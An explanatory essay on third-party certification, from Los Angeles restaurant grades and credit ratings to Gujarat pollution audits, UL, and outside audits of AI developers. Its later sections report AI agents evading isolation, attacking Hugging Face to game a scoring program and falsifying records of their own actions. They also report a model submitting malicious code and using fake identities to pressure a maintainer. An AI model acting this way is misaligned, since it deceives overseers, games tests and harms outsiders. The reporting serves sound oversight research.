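When a company hides a failure or never looks for it, buyers can learn about it only if somebody else checks. The most direct comparison between outside checks and reputation comes from restaurants in Los Angeles, where inspectors scored kitchens before and after customers could see the scores.

### Grade cards in Los Angeles

For years, Los Angeles County inspectors had given restaurants a hygiene score out of 100. They deducted five points for food at the wrong temperature, for example, and three for signs of cockroaches. But they couldn't fine anyone, and they closed a restaurant only in extreme cases. Customers could ask to see the latest report but hardly ever did.

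In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. Two months later, Los Angeles County began issuing grade cards for restaurants to display in their windows. An inspection score of 90 or more earned an A, 80 to 89 a B, and 70 to 79 a C. Restaurants that scored below 70 got a card showing their actual score.

Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, used inspection and sales records for 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. Restaurants had little time to prepare for the hygiene grade cards, and because inspectors came at random times, some received cards months before others. Average hygiene scores rose from about 75 to 90, but much of the rise came from two changes in the scoring rules. After adjusting for those changes, they estimated that compulsory cards raised scores by 4.4 points, or 5.3%.

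Customers gave restaurants a reason to improve. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue didn't change with its hygiene. With compulsory cards, restaurants graded A earned 5.7% more than before, or nearly $15,000 a year on average, while those graded B gained 0.7% and those graded C lost 1%. The county was already paying for the inspections, so publishing the results cost little more than the cards.

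In some cities within the county, restaurants could at first choose whether to display their card. Scores there still rose by 3.25 points. Although restaurants could have made their own posters years earlier, Jin and Leslie suggest that they lacked a standard format that customers would recognise. But these restaurants may also have expected their city to make the cards compulsory soon, as most cities did within a year.

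The cards affected inspectors too. Once a grade depended on the score, an implausible number of restaurants scored exactly 90, probably because inspectors overlooked small faults to spare restaurants a B. *Mandatory Disclosure, Letter-Grade Systems, and Corruption* (2020), a study of the Los Angeles grades, warns that seemingly minor design choices can promote regulatory capture, in which officials serve the businesses they regulate. Still, points lost for faults such as poor ventilation and damaged walls fell by 19%. Inspectors can't easily ignore such faults, because the next inspector will see them, so at least some of the improvement was probably real.

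### How clean were the chains without cards?

In a second study, *Reputational Incentives for Restaurant Hygiene*, Jin and Leslie (2009) asked whether reputation had kept any kitchens clean before the cards were introduced. Restaurant chains should have had the strongest reason to be careful, because a customer who gets a bad meal at one branch may avoid the others. The study covers 127,111 inspections of 24,304 restaurants between July 1995 and December 1998.

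| Restaurants | Average score before cards | Average score after cards |
|---|---|---|
| Chain branches owned by the company | 82.9 | 92.7 |
| Chain branches owned by franchisees | 81.8 | 92.9 |
| Burger King, owned by the company | 87.0 | 94.0 |
| Burger King, owned by franchisees | 82.1 | 94.1 |
| Independent restaurants (estimate) | 76 | 89 |

The estimate for independents assumes that chains accounted for the same share of inspections in both periods. The new scoring rules raised scores for all restaurants, so the gaps between types of restaurant are more informative than the rise over time.

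Before hygiene grade cards, chain restaurants scored 3.7 points higher than similar independents in the same city. Once the cards arrived, independents improved by 3.9 points more than chains. If chains had led only because they could keep a kitchen clean more cheaply, their lead should have lasted. Jin and Leslie calculate that reputation had improved hygiene at chains by about 70% as much as the cards later improved it at independents, which is a large effect given that customers can't see the kitchen.

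Franchisees took less care, as Tirole's theory of shared reputations would predict, because other branches shared the damage if customers fell ill. Before the cards, franchised branches scored about one point lower than company-owned ones, and almost five points lower at Burger King. The gap disappeared when each branch had to show its own grade. At McDonald's, however, franchised branches scored slightly higher than company-owned ones even before the cards. A careless business selling a product built on a famous developer's AI model could exploit the developer's name much as some franchisees exploited their chain's.

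Some independents may also have stayed clean to keep regular customers. The ranking of districts by hygiene barely changed in the two years before the cards were introduced, then changed greatly afterwards, which suggests that diners in some districts had known more about their local kitchens than diners elsewhere. This evidence is weaker, because more direct measures of repeat business, such as the number of people working in local hotels, gave contradictory results.

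Even with reputation as an incentive, about three-quarters of the city's restaurants would have missed an A, the top grade, before the grade cards. Only 11% of restaurants belonged to chains.

### Did fewer people fall ill?

In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) found that the evidence does not support the most famous finding from Los Angeles, that restaurant grade cards cut hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20%. Officials and commentators cited that finding in 61% of the debates over adopting restaurant grades that the researchers identified.

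A large salmonella outbreak, apparently caused mainly by contaminated eggs from one ranch, had hit Southern California in the mid-1990s, and illness was already falling when the cards were introduced. In 1998 the rate of reported salmonella cases fell by 20% in Los Angeles and by 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which had no restaurant grades. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the rest of Southern California, they estimated a similar effect there, even though those areas had no cards.

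Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply under the same title, defended their comparison with California as a whole, but they too found no significant decline relative to the rest of Southern California. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, questioned whether grades in one county could have cut illness across the region at once. Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018) reports a more recent study that compared New York City with the rest of New York State. Local outbreaks could distort that comparison too.

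Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so the cards still seem to have changed what customers chose and how restaurants behaved. It is unclear whether they made anyone healthier. A certificate can improve what the certifier measures while having much less effect on the harm people care about.

### Why a certifier may reveal little

The county paid its inspectors regardless of the grades they gave. Many private certifiers are paid by the companies they judge, which is known as issuer-pays. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, showed that under this arrangement a certifier without competitors may reveal almost nothing, even if it never lies.

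Suppose that products vary evenly in value from $0 to $100, and that buyers can't tell them apart. A certifier offers a certificate to any seller who pays $49. Buyers assume that a product without one is worthless, so every seller pays, and buyers still can't tell good products from bad ones. Certified products sell for their average value of $50, of which the certifier keeps $49.

The certifier would earn much less by publishing each product's true value, because sellers of poor products would no longer pay. Its most profitable fee would be $25. Sellers of products worth more than $50 would pay it, and the other products would sell uncertified for their average value of $25. The certifier would collect an average of $12.50 per seller, about a quarter of what it earns by revealing nothing.

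If some products harm buyers, the certifier does best by setting a minimum standard that excludes them. Buyers then learn only that a certified product isn't one of the worst. In Lizzeri's model, competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure, but the model assumes that certifiers keep to their announced rules. In practice, a seller who can choose between certifiers may look for a lenient one.

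*Rating the Raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) tests the common argument that certifiers stay honest to protect their reputations. It models a credit rating agency that can earn extra fees by giving good ratings to bad investments. Investors become suspicious only when a highly rated investment fails. In this model, reputation keeps the agency honest only if enough of its income comes from sources other than rating complex products. If those products become a major source of income, the agency is sometimes too lenient, and it always inflates its ratings once its reputation is good enough.

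The condition for a careful seller also shows how a boom can make a certification agency dishonest. Suppose an agency earns $100 million a year from being trusted, values next year's dollar at 90 cents and has a 5% chance each year of getting caught if it is lenient. It will turn down extra fees of up to $45 million a year. It would therefore stay honest if leniency brought in an extra $20 million a year, but not if a boom in complex products raised that to $60 million.

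Under issuer-pays certification, buyers therefore have to rely on the certifier's reputation instead of the seller's. This could still help, because buyers may find it easier to monitor one certifier than many sellers. But a certifier also has a reputation among the sellers who pay it, and they may prefer one known for being lenient.

### Credit ratings and Arthur Andersen

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled thousands of home loans into securities that few investors could assess for themselves. The banks chose and paid the agencies that rated these securities. According to the US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011), Moody's, one of the largest agencies, earned 33% of its revenue from rating such products in 2000 and 44% in 2006. In 2006 Moody's gave its top rating, AAA, to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day. It later downgraded 83% of them.

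Honest mistakes contributed, since the agencies' models badly underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide. But there is also evidence of bias. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a study of companies rated by both an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid one. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Many financial rules required investors to use ratings, so the agencies kept much of their business even after investors stopped trusting them.

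Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, had far more to lose than it could earn from any one client. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid it $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, together well under 1% of Andersen's revenue. Andersen still approved accounts that hid large debts and overstated profits.

The Houston partners who handled Enron had a different stake from the rest of Arthur Andersen, because their careers depended on this one client. A Burger King franchisee's stake differs from the chain's in much the same way. Carl Bass, an expert in Andersen's central standards group, objected to some of Enron's accounting. Andersen took him off Enron matters after Enron complained, so the client was able to get the firm's internal check removed.

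Enron collapsed in December 2001, and in June 2002 a jury convicted its auditor, Andersen, of obstructing justice because staff had destroyed documents. By the end of August the firm had stopped auditing public companies. The US Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. Clients left because of the criminal case as well as lost trust, so damage to Andersen's reputation was only part of the punishment. Even the risk of losing the whole firm had not made the Houston partners careful.

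### Privacy seals and breast implants

TRUSTe sold websites a seal certifying that they met its privacy standards. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, compared sites with and without the seal, using data from a service that tested websites for problems such as spam and unwanted software. About 5.4% of the sites with the seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of those without it.

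TRUSTe's requirements were so easy to meet that even dubious sites could get its seal. Those sites had the most to gain from looking respectable, whereas well-known shops hardly needed the seal. Most sites with the seal were still trustworthy, and spam isn't the same as a breach of privacy, but visitors were wrong to trust a site more because it had the seal. Edelman found that sites with a stricter seal from the Better Business Bureau, a non-profit that handles customer complaints, were slightly more trustworthy than average.

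TRUSTe also failed to do checks it had promised. The US Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that the company had skipped more than 1,000 yearly reviews of certified sites between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 to settle the case.

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants to several hundred thousand women and filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical kind. European law required an outside body to approve PIP's quality controls, and PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a respected German certifier. TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance, so PIP's staff could hide the evidence. TÜV Rheinland didn't test the implants or examine the purchase records, which could have shown that PIP was buying too little approved silicone.

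French regulators discovered the fraud in 2010. Surgeons had reported that unusually many implants had ruptured, so the regulators inspected the factory and found the industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland had been deceived, but its own method had made that easy. In 2017 the European Court of Justice ruled that the law hadn't generally required certifiers to make surprise visits or test the devices. A new European law that year required surprise visits at least once every five years.

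### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

These failures have several possible causes, and nobody can rerun them with a better-designed audit. Duflo and colleagues were able to compare audit designs in the Indian state of Gujarat, where a court order had required highly polluting factories to hire private auditors since 1996. The auditors measured each factory's pollution three times a year and reported to the state regulator.

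The original rules required auditors to have technical qualifications and get a new licence every two years. Auditors couldn't audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify them for false reports. But factories chose and paid their auditors. They paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, when an honest audit of a typical textile factory cost around 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

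The researchers randomly placed about half of 473 factories under a new system for two years. It differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
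- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The engineers also made surprise visits to factories under the old system, where auditors didn't know that anyone might check their work. Those auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. Misreporting was particularly bad for soot and dust. Duflo and colleagues report that auditors found 7% of factories over the limit when 59% really were. Auditors put 73% of factories just below the limit, where a report would pass without looking suspiciously good.

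Under the old system, a clean report was therefore almost no help to the regulator in judging whether a factory met the limit on soot and dust. Auditors passed 93% of factories, but only 41% complied. Even if auditors passed every compliant factory, only about 44% of those with a clean report were within the limit, compared with 41% of all factories.

The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Across all pollutants, the results imply that at most about 66% of passing readings were correct under the old system, compared with up to 92% under the new one. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

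Factories also polluted less. Six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower, about a fifth of the typical spread in readings. The dirtiest factories improved most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to around 10% of the factories, so factories had good reason to fear an accurate report.

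Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. If factories could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with some repeat checks. If an assigned auditor were paid too little to cover the work, it would still be tempted to make up readings. Higher pay without repeat checks might only increase the auditor's profit.

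The trial is the strongest evidence that an audit's design can determine whether its results are reliable. But the new system didn't end false reporting, and a two-year trial can't show whether factories and auditors would eventually have learned to cheat it. Other industries have been slow to go this far. After Enron, the United States created a body to oversee auditors and restricted the other services they could sell to their clients. Three former heads of the financial regulator asked Congress to require companies to change auditors regularly, but it didn't. Companies still choose and pay their own auditors.

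### How insurers and building codes backed Underwriters Laboratories

Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which tests electrical goods and other products, has a much better record even though manufacturers pay it. William Merrill, an electrical engineer, founded it in 1894 after insurers sent him to Chicago to examine the electrical installations at the World's Fair. Insurers funded UL's early work, and because they also covered fire losses, they would have lost money if it had approved dangerous wiring.

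Building codes in many American towns and cities also require equipment to have a recognised laboratory's approval, and an inspector can refuse an installation without it. The federal workplace safety agency has similar rules for much of the electrical equipment that employers use, and it decides which laboratories qualify. A manufacturer that loses its approval can therefore lose much of its market, even if shoppers have never noticed the UL mark.

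UL also keeps checking products after approving them. Its staff visit factories several times a year, usually without warning, and compare the products being made with the design they tested. It would have been much riskier under such a system for PIP to use an approved material for the paperwork and a cheaper one for the product. TÜV Rheinland's American subsidiary is one of the laboratories that the workplace agency recognises, so the same brand name can be used for very different kinds of checks.

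It is hard to measure how many fires UL has prevented, because wiring, building materials and smoke alarms all improved over the same period. Manufacturers have also deceived UL. In 1980 the owner of Federal Pacific Electric, which made circuit breakers for American homes, disclosed that the company had obtained UL approvals through deceptive practices. Some of those breakers can fail to cut the power when a circuit overloads, and many remained in homes for decades.

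### When certificates have informed buyers

| Certificate | Who chose the certifier | Who paid | Surprise checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles restaurant grades | The county | The county | Two or three a year |
| Mortgage ratings before 2008 | The issuer | The issuer | None |
| TRUSTe seal | The website | The website | Weak, and TRUSTe skipped many yearly reviews |
| PIP's certificate | PIP | PIP | None |
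| Gujarat audits, old system | The factory | The factory | None of the auditors' measurements |
| Gujarat audits, new system | Researchers, at random | A central fund | 20% of the auditors' measurements |
| UL approval | The manufacturer | The manufacturer | Several a year |

Issuer-pays certification is clearly risky, but UL's record suggests that it doesn't always fail. The more useful certificates in the table all involved surprise checks of the real kitchen, chimney or production line. The cases are few and hand-picked, so they can't prove a rule. But surprise checks plausibly help, since a company that knows when an inspector is coming can behave differently for a day. A certifier also has less freedom to be lenient if somebody with no stake in the client's business may repeat its work.

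Certificates have also worked best when somebody acted on bad results. Diners avoided restaurants with a C grade, building inspectors refused unapproved equipment, and Gujarat's regulator could shut down a factory. The inspectors and regulators mattered because most homeowners couldn't judge a circuit breaker and most of the people breathing factory smoke weren't the factory's customers. A certificate that protects people other than the buyer probably needs a law or an insurer to back it.

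A simple grade works only if buyers broadly want the same thing. Almost everyone wants a restaurant to have a clean kitchen, but Leslie, interviewed by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005), warned that grade cards might work less well for American health insurance plans, because some people want the cheapest care and others the best. Plans might also change their services to earn a better grade, even where the criteria didn't suit their patients. A single safety grade for AI would have the first of these problems if a hospital cared mostly about accuracy and a bank about data security.

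Regular checks are expensive, too. According to the Transparency Policy Project, Los Angeles needed about 75,000 restaurant inspections in 2003 to keep its grades up to date. Most of those inspections could use the same checklist, because kitchens are similar and inspectors can measure whether food is cold enough. Proposals for licensed AI certifiers can copy the random assignment and surprise visits, but the certifiers would also need safety tests as reliable as a thermometer.

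## What can outside audits of AI developers establish?

No AI safety test is yet as dependable as a thermometer, but auditors can also examine a developer's records, which show who can copy its models, what it tested before a release and what managers decided when a test went badly. Brundage and colleagues describe how outsiders could do this. Some of them work for organisations that assess AI developers or might sell audits, such as METR and the testing company UL Solutions, so they have an interest in such audits being adopted.

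### From contract to report

An audit starts with a contract that specifies what the auditor will examine and how certain the conclusions need to be. If a developer claims that nobody outside a team of twelve can copy its model weights, for example, the developer and auditor have to agree which models the claim covers and what evidence would confirm it. Brundage and colleagues want these contracts to use standard terms, partly so that developers can't shop around for a favourable auditor.

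The developer then gives the auditor access to its systems and records. An auditor studying a model's behaviour may test it with the safety filters switched off, to see what someone who bypassed them could do. To check the claim about weights, the auditor would want access logs, security reports and interviews with the people who run the servers. Thieves and competitors could also use this material, so the auditor might have to read it on the developer's premises or on a monitored laptop.

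With that access, the auditor can run tests that the developer has never seen, repeat some of the developer's own, and compare written rules with practice. If two managers are supposed to approve every release, the auditor can check whether the last ten releases have both signatures. The developer can correct factual errors in the draft report but can't dictate the conclusions. If the developer refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it. The board receives the full report, and the public may get a shorter version without trade secrets.

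Brundage and colleagues recommend auditing the whole company, because an accurate finding about one product can mislead people about the rest. A developer may guard its public chatbot well and neglect a more powerful model that only its staff use. Its customer login may be secure while its training servers are easy to break into. A model that is harmless in conversation can become dangerous when the developer connects it to tools that act on its answers.

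### Four levels of assurance

The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how far to trust an audit. The costs are loose estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor relies on | What an outsider could conclude | What the audit could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–$600,000 | Tests of one system, some internal documents and the developer's word | Testers found no sign that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Gaps between documents and practice, and anything hidden |
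| AAL-2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Mainly evidence the auditor gathers, including logs and interviews | The developer reported its test results correctly and followed its release rules | Problems outside the sample, secret training runs and careful fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | Full access and continuous monitoring | The developer has no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that involves tampering with the monitoring |
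| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Several audit teams, tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | The developer kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

At AAL-1, an auditor checking the claim about weights would read the security policy and accept a signed statement that the developer follows it. At AAL-2, the auditor would check a sample of access logs and interview staff. At AAL-3, the auditor could watch the logs continuously and inspect any system. At AAL-4, the auditor would also allow for the possibility that the developer had forged the logs.

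In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought that only AAL-1 could be achieved immediately. They expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year, and the higher levels in 2027 at the earliest. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

AAL-1 and AAL-2 audits can find mistakes and sloppiness but are much less likely to detect deliberate fraud. Volkswagen, which programmed its cars to cheat on emissions tests, might well have passed such an audit. A buyer who relies on one still has to believe that the developer is basically honest, so part of the assurance comes from the developer's reputation.

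Even the most expensive audits cost far less than the roughly $20 million a year that a good check was worth in the earlier example, where the firm needed a large premium to stay careful.

### Who lets outsiders in, and on what terms

METR says it has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It doesn't list xAI, Mistral or any Chinese developers, though they may work with other evaluators.

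METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a joint exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning, and explained how they used and monitored AI internally. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but lacked the means to protect them well against countermeasures. Customers could not have learned this from the companies' products.

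The companies couldn't veto the report, whereas some earlier agreements had required METR to submit its findings for approval. But each company could remove its own confidential information, and could quietly leave the exercise before approving any of it for publication. Readers therefore can't tell whether another company joined and then left. METR also dropped some unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that mattered little to its main conclusions. It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, although these would be particularly useful to a buyer choosing a developer.

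An evaluator that depends on developers' goodwill can still criticise them. METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report, which argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR publicly concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim, though METR did not show that the risk was high.

### What the law requires

American state laws require developers to disclose outside evaluation but not to arrange any. California requires large frontier developers to report how much outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model's catastrophic risks. A developer could apparently comply by reporting that none did. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, copies this rule. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the two states' transparency reports as identical.

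New York's original bill would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, but amendments removed that requirement, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). California's final law has no audit requirement either, although the state's own AI policy working group had recommended one (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). Developers will have to disclose incidents within 72 hours in New York, compared with 15 days in California (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)).

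The European Union's AI Act goes further. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them and report serious incidents, and it lets the European Commission run its own evaluations. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Under the version published in July 2025, they must also have independent evaluators test a model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have looked for a qualified evaluator and not found one. These tests are much narrower than an audit of the company that built the model.

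International promises are vaguer. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026, but Google and Meta didn't. The Next Web reported that the text sets no deadlines and promises outside testing only "where appropriate", which leaves signatories largely free to decide when to allow it.

### What METR found inside OpenAI

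After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another were exchanging messages, and that around 700 joined the attack. OpenAI had given them cybersecurity tasks, but flaws in the test made many of the tasks impossible to solve in the permitted way. The agents looked for ways to fool the scoring program, and seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how that program worked.

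The agents also researched how to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained falsified entries, though all the falsifications it found were small experiments. Developers and auditors rely on these transcripts to learn what an AI system did, so they may need copies that the system can't alter.

The timeline shows that an earlier repair failed to stop the behaviour. Agents were already using a message board in late June. In early July, OpenAI paused some tests, fixed a security weakness and erased the board. It began restarting the tests on 7 July, and within about a day agents were communicating again.

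METR had far more access than any customer. It saw about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. Such interviews depend on employees feeling free to talk, and they may feel less free since OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI.

The visit was supposed to take two days but took six, partly because METR pointed out gaps in the data and OpenAI supplied more. To test whether the final set was nearly complete, METR picked 100 messages from the board at random and checked whether its data included the agent that wrote each one. It concluded that the agents in its data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Other auditors could use the same method to check a company's claim that it has handed everything over.

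But OpenAI controlled which questions METR could answer. The investigation didn't cover whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far its security had failed, how training had produced the behaviour or whether the company had responded adequately. The agreed period began on 26 June, but METR saw only one transcript from before 6 July. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the report. METR said that nothing important to its conclusions was missing, apart from cuts it pointed out.

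METR admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of its decisions about drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. There was also far too much text for three people to read, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, and couldn't rule out that these agents had misrepresented the text.

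Preparing for an outside review can also expose failures. In July, Anthropic reported three cases in which its models broke into real systems during tests, which it had found by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff assembling transcripts for METR in August found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

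### What the UK institute found about Claude Mythos 5

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) disclosed that in ten of those runs, models had taken action against real people or organisations unconnected to the exercise. Nine of the ten involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which the institute had run 43 times (Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026)). In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to put pressure on its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no evidence of harm.

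To examine why the model had done this, the institute's researchers recreated the situation in a simulation and added more and more evidence that the maintainer was a real outsider (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). When they asked Mythos 5 directly, it increasingly agreed that an attack would harm a real person, but it kept attacking when they let it continue its task. Even after they added a note explicitly telling it not to attack, it did so in 3 of 25 runs. A customer who had only asked the model whether such an attack was acceptable might have got a reassuring answer.

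They also tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
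| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

A buyer could have learned almost nothing about this risk from the developer's name. The simple average is about 14% for the five Anthropic models and 13% for the three OpenAI models, but the Anthropic models range from 0% to 60%. Even a buyer who had correctly judged Anthropic to be the more careful company could have chosen the worst model in the table.

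The institute could read the models' full reasoning and switch off their cybersecurity filters, which ordinary customers can't do. Its results therefore don't show how often the products on sale would behave this way. The original incident was partly the institute's fault, because it had left the models connected to the internet without monitoring designed for the exercise, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible. Outside testing can itself endanger strangers. The institute is giving METR access to the transcripts for an independent review.

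### Limits that access alone can't remove

The newer Claude models behaved much better in the institute's scenarios, but Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models were safer or just better at recognising a test. Mythos 5 considered whether it was in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer models did much more often. A model that recognises a test may behave unusually well, much as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests.

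Recognising a simulation can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra usually stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. It attacked in 32% of runs, perhaps partly because it thought nobody would be hurt. Its attacks still broke the rules of the task, but they are weaker evidence of what it would do to a real person.

Tests also cover only a sample of situations. If an auditor runs 1,000 tests and sees no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. For a developer whose systems are used a hundred million times a day, that rate would mean about 300,000 failures daily. To show that failures happen less than once in a million uses, an auditor would need about three million tests without a failure, and the tests would have to resemble real use.

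A developer may change the model, its filters or the tools it can use after an audit. Brundage and colleagues propose that each certificate should list the conditions it depends on and lapse when those conditions change. For example, a certificate for a model that can only answer questions could lapse when the developer lets it send emails. But there is no consensus on how large a change should trigger a new audit, and a developer that updates its systems every week could spend much of its time waiting for approval.

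Auditors also lack an agreed standard for how safe a model must be. In Gujarat, auditors could compare a factory's emissions with a legal limit, but if a model attacks outsiders in 0.3% of test scenarios, an auditor has no comparable limit for deciding whether to pass it. Auditors can still check whether a developer has kept its promises and whether its evidence supports its claims, as METR did with Anthropic's risk report. However, a developer that promises very little would easily pass such an audit.

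### Private certifiers with a public licence

In 2019 Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed "regulatory markets". The government would set the outcomes it wanted, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve them. Developers would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, and the regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods. A regulator that failed to achieve the outcomes could lose its licence.

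The policy analyst Dean Ball has argued for a similar system, which he calls private governance and compares to bank supervision. Supporters of these plans think lawmakers understand AI less well than developers do, and that fixed rules would soon be outdated. According to the Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, a non-profit called Fathom turned Ball's proposal into model legislation. Fathom also backed a California bill, SB 813, that would have shielded developers from some lawsuits if they met an accredited private body's standards. The bill failed in 2026.

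Connecticut has gone furthest, with a law passed in spring 2026 that lets the state's consumer-protection department approve up to five independent verification organisations in a multi-year pilot. Their certificates will help developers defend themselves in court but won't protect them completely. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed organisations to audit how they manage risk and report to federal overseers.

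The Institute for Law and AI objects that developers would typically choose and pay their own certifiers under these plans. Certifiers would then have a reason to be lenient to win business, as credit rating agencies did before 2008. Legal protection could make the problem worse. If a certificate saved a developer $50 million in expected damages, the developer would have a strong reason to seek out the certifier most likely to grant it. The institute would instead require developers to carry liability insurance, so that the insurer judging the risk would lose money by underestimating it.

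Supporters of licensed certifiers can reply that a public authority could withdraw a lenient certifier's licence, whereas TRUSTe's customers had only the company's word. But the authority would first have to discover the leniency. UL's record shows that manufacturers can pay for testing without making it worthless, though inspectors and insurers backed UL's approvals.

Brundage and colleagues accept much of the objection. They think paying auditors the same whatever they find isn't enough, because an auditor may still hope for repeat business. They want lead auditors to own no shares in the companies they audit, and an official body to audit the auditors. They also call for progress by the end of 2026 towards payment models that don't make auditors depend on their clients.

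Limiting an auditor's dependence on one client will be difficult when there are so few frontier developers. In other fields, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's income can count as a threat to its independence. Even an auditor with five equally large clients would get 20% of its income from each.

A state could address the objection to developers choosing their own certifiers by assigning private certifiers at random and paying them from a common fund, as the researchers did in Gujarat. Developers might complain that an assigned certifier lacked the right expertise, which is a reasonable concern while so few people can do this work.

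### Rewarding a certifier that finds nothing

Even a government that pays certifiers itself could reward the wrong behaviour. In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) model a regulatory market in which developers and private regulators adapt to each other. They warn against "bounty incentives", which pay a regulator only when it catches unsafe behaviour.

Suppose that a thorough inspection costs $1 million more than a superficial one, and that developers cut corners only if their regulator is superficial. If there is a $10 million bounty for catching violations, thorough regulators never collect it because the developers they inspect behave well. Superficial regulators never collect it either, because they don't notice the violations. But they save $1 million per inspection, so the thorough regulators gradually disappear.

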